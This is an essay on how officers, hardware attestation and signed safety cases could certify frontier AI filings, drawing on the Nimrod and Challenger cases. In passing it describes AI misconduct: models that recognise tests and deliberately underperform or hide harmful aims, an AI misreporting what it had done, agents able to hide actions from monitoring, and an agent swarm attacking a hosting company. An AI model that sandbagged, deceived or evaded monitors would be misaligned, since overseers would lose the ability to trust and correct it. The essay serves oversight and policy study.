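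The prototype also ran much simpler tests than a regulator would want for catastrophic risks. In tests for those risks, a model may work for hours with a web browser and other tools, which are difficult to seal inside a protected environment. And a single overall score leaves out what METR learned by looking at how Sol reached its answers. If the test program counted cheating as success, the hardware would sign the highest of METR's three figures.

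### What documents missed in an emotion-recognition system

An accurate document can also leave out a problem that nobody measured. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) carried out a full self-certification of software that recognises emotions in faces. They rebuilt software that an art installation had used to change the course of a film according to the viewer's expression. They then assessed the rebuilt version's reliability and fairness against a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation.

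According to the documents, the rebuilt model was right about 54 per cent of the time. That looks mediocre but useful, since random guessing among its four emotions would be right 25 per cent of the time. Technical tests then showed that the model rated the four emotions as almost equally likely. Its average confidence in its answers was only about 27 per cent, and its *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spread probability across the emotions, was 1.38, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four options.

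The original records also did not include the age, sex or race of the people in the training images, so nobody could have checked whether the model worked equally well across these groups. The researchers estimated these details with other software and found that the images were heavily skewed towards white faces.

The confidence figure may be low partly because the model's design did not include training its outputs to behave like probabilities. The 54 per cent was still a true measure of accuracy. But an installation that changes the film on nearly even odds may behave erratically, and a certificate that listed only accuracy would not have shown that risk.

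Autischer and colleagues then improved the model to 68 per cent accuracy and 79 per cent confidence, and concluded that it met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. The model was right for only 46 per cent of faces of people over 70. They accepted this because older people weren't the installation's main audience, but said that other uses would require a fix. Because this was a self-certification, the people who made that judgement had also built the system.

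### What the officer must still vouch for

Technical attestation and the officer's signature therefore cover different parts of the filing.

| Subject | What technical attestation could show | What a person must vouch for |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | These chips ran this code and performed this many operations | The list of runs and clusters is complete, and the total counts the right stages |
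| Evaluation result | This test program ran on this model and produced this score | The test suits the danger, and the set-up was strong enough to reveal it |
| Other results | Nobody has changed the published records | The developer left out nothing relevant |
| Released model | Its hash matches that of the tested model | The model didn't hide its abilities during the test |

The last entry may be the hardest, because a model that recognised a test could deliberately do badly in it, and the hardware would still correctly record that the test had run. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of being evaluated. No officer can know for certain that a model did its best, so a fair certificate would cover what the developer did to find out. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the science of evaluations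 is so immature that many important properties may remain impossible to verify, even on secure hardware.

Technical records would make the officer's signature more valuable. If the developer's hardware had signed a report of 1.07 × 10^26 training operations and the officer had received it, the officer could hardly claim to have believed a lower figure. The records would also narrow the certification to matters that an officer can investigate, such as whether the team rented chips or ran an evaluation that the records don't cover.

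### Readiness and objections

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for checking or controlling how people use AI hardware. The mechanisms most useful for the invented filing differ widely in how ready they are.

| Tool | Readiness in April 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | Usable now | Omit chips that the developer owns |
| Physical inspection | Usable now | Takes a lot of labour and isn't continuous |
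| Trusted execution environments | Need research and development | Unproven for large clusters and determined attackers |
| Hashed checkpoints and reruns | Need research and development | Exact reruns are difficult |
| Tamper-resistant meters in chips | Need research and development | No working prototype |

Ansari cites an estimate that meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to contain them. If chip companies had started in 2026, regulators could have expected to rely on the meters in the early 2030s. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about a separate secure processor that data centres could add to existing chips. They thought engineers could design and test it in less than two years. Seventeen months later, Ansari still classed that design as needing research.

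One objection to signed records is that they only shift the need for trust to the system that signs them. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), an attacker who compromises that system can produce valid records for a corrupted training run. Outsiders also can't expose the fraud by training the model again and comparing hashes, because the second model would differ slightly even without fraud. The prototype in *AIBoMGen* signs everything with a single key, so one theft would undermine every record. If a developer controls that key, the signature adds little to the officer's word.

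Another objection is that the tools could reveal trade secrets or give governments too much power over computing. O'Gara et al. and Baker et al. both take this seriously and recommend limits on what inspectors can see. Hashes and protected environments help by letting a regulator check a claim without receiving the model. The danger is greater with hardware that also lets a government switch chips off, but a regulator doesn't need that power to check a filing.

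Much of the pessimism about security comes from studies of international treaties, in which the cheat might be a government with intelligence agencies. A regulator in California or New York would usually face a company, whose staff can report it and whose officers are subject to the courts. Ansari argues that even treaty inspectors should aim for hardware that shows signs of tampering, since nobody can make it tamper-proof. For a domestic regulator, a broken seal on a meter would be a good reason to open an investigation, even if the regulator couldn't tell from it how many operations the developer had hidden.

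## Attestation for safety cases

Claim (c) is the hardest part of the invented filing to certify, because no chip can sign a record showing that a risk is acceptable. The evidence for that judgement is incomplete, since nobody can test every way people will use a model. The people who write the safety case also work for a company that wants to release the model.

Claim (c) is also vague because it doesn't mention a context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) both tie a safety case to a particular context. Claim (c) would be worded the same whether the developer offered Model M to fifty vetted companies or let anyone download it.

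### A safety case that became paperwork

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. In the *Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that careful work would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

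Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so writing the safety case became a box-ticking exercise. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified", but didn't tell the ministry those figures when it presented the work as finished. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without having read BAE's reports.

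Signing a general statement that the aircraft was safe would not have helped, because people who sincerely believed it could have signed. Narrower statements are much harder to sign by habit. BAE could not honestly have signed "we have resolved every hazard except the following", and QinetiQ could not honestly have signed "I have read the reports".

### Claim (c) as a tree of smaller claims

Suppose the developer will offer Model M only through its own online service, where it can monitor use. Annex 2 covers the danger that criminals might use the model to make a biological weapon and the danger that the model might secretly work against its developer. The numbered claims in the table support (c), and each has its own supporting claims.

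| Claim | Kind | Signer |
|---|---|---|
| (c) The remaining catastrophic risk from offering Model M through the developer's service is acceptable until 30 June 2027 | Judgement | Chief executive |
| 1. Model M is unlikely to give criminals decisive help with a biological weapon | Judgement | Head of safety |
| 1.1 Nine of the ten evaluations in Annex 1 found no dangerous ability, and the tenth found one | Fact | Head of evaluations |
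| 1.2 The evaluation team spent four weeks trying to get the model's best performance, using the methods listed | Method | Head of evaluations |
| 2. The safeguards would stop most people who sought such help | Judgement | Head of safety |
| 2.1 Outside testers attacked the safeguards for 500 hours and got past them twice | Fact | Lead outside tester |
| 2.2 The developer changed the safeguards and repeated both attacks, which then failed | Fact | Head of security |
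| 3. Model M is unlikely to work secretly against the developer | Judgement | Head of safety |
| 3.1 The research team looked for signs of this in the ways listed, and found only the signs listed | Method | Head of the research team |

Each kind of claim needs different words above the signature:

> **Fact:** I declare under penalty of perjury that this claim is true and correct.
>
> **Method:** I directed this work. I declare under penalty of perjury that the team took the steps listed, and that I have not left out any result I know of that counts against this claim.
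>
> **Judgement:** I believe this claim for the reasons given. I have read the objections in Annex 2, and I know of no serious contrary evidence that the annex omits.

A method claim describes what people did, so records can contradict it, but it doesn't cover whether the method was good. The wording for a judgement also includes two facts, that the signer has read the objections and that they know of no serious evidence missing from the annex. If the head of safety had received a damning memo and left it out, an investigator could prove the second statement false without proving what they privately believed about the model.

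The chief executive signs (c) because an evaluation team can estimate a risk but can't decide whether it is worth taking. Arguably no one at the company should decide that for the public. A legislature or regulator could set the acceptable level of risk, and the chief executive would then certify only that the developer's estimate was below that level.

### What behavioural tests can support

Claim 3 is the hardest to support with test results, because a model that secretly works against its developer might behave well whenever it recognises a test. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue more generally that a clean test record can't show that a model has no harmful aim. Tests record what a model does, and a model that hides a harmful aim during testing leaves the same record as one that never had it. They accept that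 tests can show that a model has an ability and can set limits on narrower problems such as bias.

The argument is correct for a model that hides its aim perfectly, but tests still provide some evidence if hiding sometimes fails. Suppose the head of safety starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that Model M has a hidden aim, and suppose a model without one would always pass. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that Model M has a hidden aim after a clean result.

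| Chance that the tests would expose a hidden aim | Chance of a hidden aim after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 5% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

Nobody knows which row applies to a frontier model. A developer could train hidden aims into some models and count how many its testers find, but a planted aim may be easier to find than one that arose on its own.

OpenAI's experience supports part of the argument. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that pre-release evaluations had missed. Those evaluations were not enough, but OpenAI found the failures by observing the model in use and turned them into new tests.

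Tests can also catch deception that a model doesn't hide well. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done.

Seth and Sankarapu want to supplement tests with evidence from inside the model. One tool is a *linear probe*, a simple program that looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity. In a study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. At those rates, if only one response in 1,000 were deceptive, about ten of every eleven flagged responses would be honest.

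They therefore propose a trial that combines probes with two other checks. Researchers would disable parts of the model to see which ones a behaviour depends on, and compare the model before and after its safety training. An outside verifier would repeat the work in a trusted execution environment and publish the outcome even if it was unfavourable. They expect probes and some smaller-scale versions of the other work to be practical now on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but not the full set of checks on the largest models. They concede that this evidence could prove as fragile as the tests it is meant to supplement.

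Seth and Sankarapu's claim about what governments demand is weaker. SB 53 requires honest reporting of risk assessments, not a guarantee that a model has no hidden aims. They also write that California dropped SB 1047's civil penalties from SB 53, but SB 53 does have civil penalties. SB 53 was one of only four laws and policies, out of 21, that they checked against the original texts.

No one could honestly certify from test results alone that Model M has no hidden aims. The head of the research team can certify the search in claim 3.1, and the head of safety can give an opinion about what the search implies.

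### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two months later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

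The guidelines set out an internal procedure, which 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese press report, describes in detail:

1. The training team writes a case that covers how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. Another team member writes a dissent report, which looks for flaws and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
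3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run.
4. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.
5. If a new discovery, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, the company starts a plan to pause all the affected runs.

This procedure addresses several of the Nimrod failures because it assigns someone to look for flaws and gives auditors access to the evidence. But according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, so they wouldn't apply to claim (c). By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced, and said a model needed a safety review before each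 new stage, including release.

thezvi praised the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. One of his worries is that they work by listing dangers, and a list can omit a danger that nobody thought of. The tree for Model M has the same weakness. It doesn't mention the theft of the model, for example, and every signer could be honest about every claim without noticing.

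### One signature or several

A single senior signature makes it clear who is responsible, whereas each of five signers may assume that the others checked. But no single officer knows everything in the safety case, and each extra signer is another person who can refuse. thezvi wants board members and technical staff to have vetoes too, so that more than one level of management can stop a run.

A refusal to sign achieves little if the company can find another signer. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, Allan McDonald, a senior engineer at the company that made its booster rockets, refused to sign the recommendation to launch, and his superior signed it instead. A filing rule could require developers to name anyone who declined to sign a claim and give that person's reasons.

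The table uses both approaches. The people closest to the evidence sign the supporting claims, and the chief executive alone signs the conclusion.

### Stating a level of confidence

The word "acceptable" doesn't tell a regulator how sure the signer is. Suppose the head of safety sees a 10 per cent chance that claim 1 is wrong, a 20 per cent chance that the safeguards would then fail too, and a 1 per cent chance that claim 3 is wrong. The chance that the argument fails is then about 3 per cent:

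> 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.03

If one mistake about criminals' skills would undermine both claims 1 and 2, the 20 per cent might really be 50 per cent, which would double the total to 6 per cent. Neither figure is the chance of a catastrophe, because an argument can fail without anyone being harmed.

These numbers are partly guesses, and a regulator can't check a 3 per cent estimate against one release. Printing them could make the case look more scientific than it is. It would be better to ask for predictions that can soon be tested, such as "there is a 90 per cent chance that no outside tester will get past the safeguards within 90 days". If a developer made ten unrelated predictions that each really had a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance of five or more failing would be only about 1 in 600, so that many failures would suggest the developer had been overconfident.

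### Contrary evidence and dissent

Securities law doesn't require a company to disclose every internal objection to its opinions. A safety regulator has good reason to ask for more, since one dissenting engineer may have noticed a serious flaw. Britain's rules for offshore oil platforms already require operators to record reservations that independent verifiers express about certain safety arrangements.

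But a duty to report every doubt could make the serious ones hard to find, and some staff might keep quiet if they knew a regulator would read their objections. OpenAI's assigned dissenter partly solves both problems, because someone whose job is to object puts the objections in a single report. That person may object half-heartedly, though, so other staff should be able to add objections of their own.

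Disclosure also depends on staff being willing to speak. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the company's handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that the three researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but a confidential route to the regulator would help employees who don't trust the internal one.

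### Admitting that part of the case fails

A form could let the developer declare that it can't support one of the claims, much as New York's cybersecurity rule lets a bank admit noncompliance. Few developers would make that admission if it automatically blocked the release, but if it had no effect, a developer could admit a serious weakness and release the model anyway. The regulator could instead attach a restriction to each admission. For example, it might let a developer that couldn't support claim 2 offer Model M only to vetted customers until the developer had better safeguards.

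OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer can decide not to release a model without being legally ordered to. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so it still had a new product to sell. A company with only one model would find that decision much harder.

### Expiry and correction

A safety case can become wrong without any change to the model, for instance when somebody invents a new attack. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that the same model may respond differently to prompts its certification did not cover. Operators of British offshore platforms must review their safety cases at least every five years, which is far too long an interval for AI models that companies replace within months.

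If an attestation expires often, renewing it may become a formality, so specific events should also trigger a review. OpenAI has proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). It would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But the figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

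The tree makes a duty to correct easier to apply. If a tester finds a third way past the safeguards, the head of security must correct claim 2.2 within a fixed number of days. The head of safety must then re-sign or withdraw claim 2, and the chief executive must do the same with (c).

### An independent reviewer's signature

QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod safety case shows that a reviewer's approval can be worthless if nobody asks what the reviewer did. An outside reviewer of Annex 2 should sign a separate statement listing what they checked, what they accepted on the developer's word, and what they couldn't see.

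The second list can matter a great deal. In October 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, disclosed weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified the fixes. A verdict of "approved" alone would not have shown that the fixes were unverified.

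In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a thezvi blog post, quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which is sending six people for four months to test four claims, including that training didn't reward models for subverting their developer's intentions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. A regulator could usefully copy that rule.

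thezvi argues that the arrangement falls short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI also chose the assessors. The Gujarat experiment suggests that a regulator would get more reliable reviews by assigning and paying the reviewers itself.

A reviewer who signs also takes on some legal risk and may ask for more time or refuse the work. Limiting the signed statement to what the reviewer did keeps that risk manageable.

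### Perjury wording for facts only

The scheme uses perjury wording for facts and methods but not for judgements, where perjury would be much harder to prove. Scientists may also be more willing to give a frank opinion if an investigator can't later treat a wrong one as possible perjury.

The main danger is that developers will be dishonest in their judgements instead of their factual claims, much as dishonesty shifted to ambiguous answers in the card game that Kingsuwankul and colleagues studied. A developer might also present a fact as an opinion, by writing "we believe the safeguards performed well" instead of "testers got past them twice". The regulator should therefore decide which claims are facts, and its form should ask for the number of successful attacks. An insincere judgement could still amount to a false-statement offence.

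### Objections to personal liability

Personal liability is likely to encourage evasive drafting wherever the developer writes its own text, because an officer who fears prison will let lawyers remove anything definite. A regulator can limit this by fixing the wording, as the EPA does for water permits, and by asking for numbers. It can't stop lawyers from making the reasons behind a judgement vague, which is another argument for not applying the harshest penalties to those reasons.

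Requiring a signature can also make the signer a scapegoat. David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned. The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports his complaint that the company sprinted from launch to launch and left too little room for care. If the law had made someone in his position the only signer, that person could have taken the blame for a schedule that other people set. The chief executive should therefore sign the conclusion, because he or she can delay the release. Similarly, OpenAI's guidelines make the senior leaders in charge of a training run answerable for its safety case in their performance reviews.

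The *Nimrod Review* shows that an inquiry can blame both individuals and their organisations. Haddon-Cave criticised ten people by name, and he also blamed BAE Systems, QinetiQ and the Ministry of Defence, which had let cost-cutting distract it from safety.

The objection about candid records is harder to answer. Prosecutors would rely on internal messages to show what an officer knew, so a careful company might tell its engineers to stop writing down their doubts. The developer would then lose warnings it needs, and the regulator would lose its best evidence.

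Aviation offers a partial solution. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others, and the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An AI law could similarly protect an engineer who records a concern, and treat an officer's disclosure of that concern as evidence of good faith. The law shouldn't protect an officer who read the concern and left it out of the filing.
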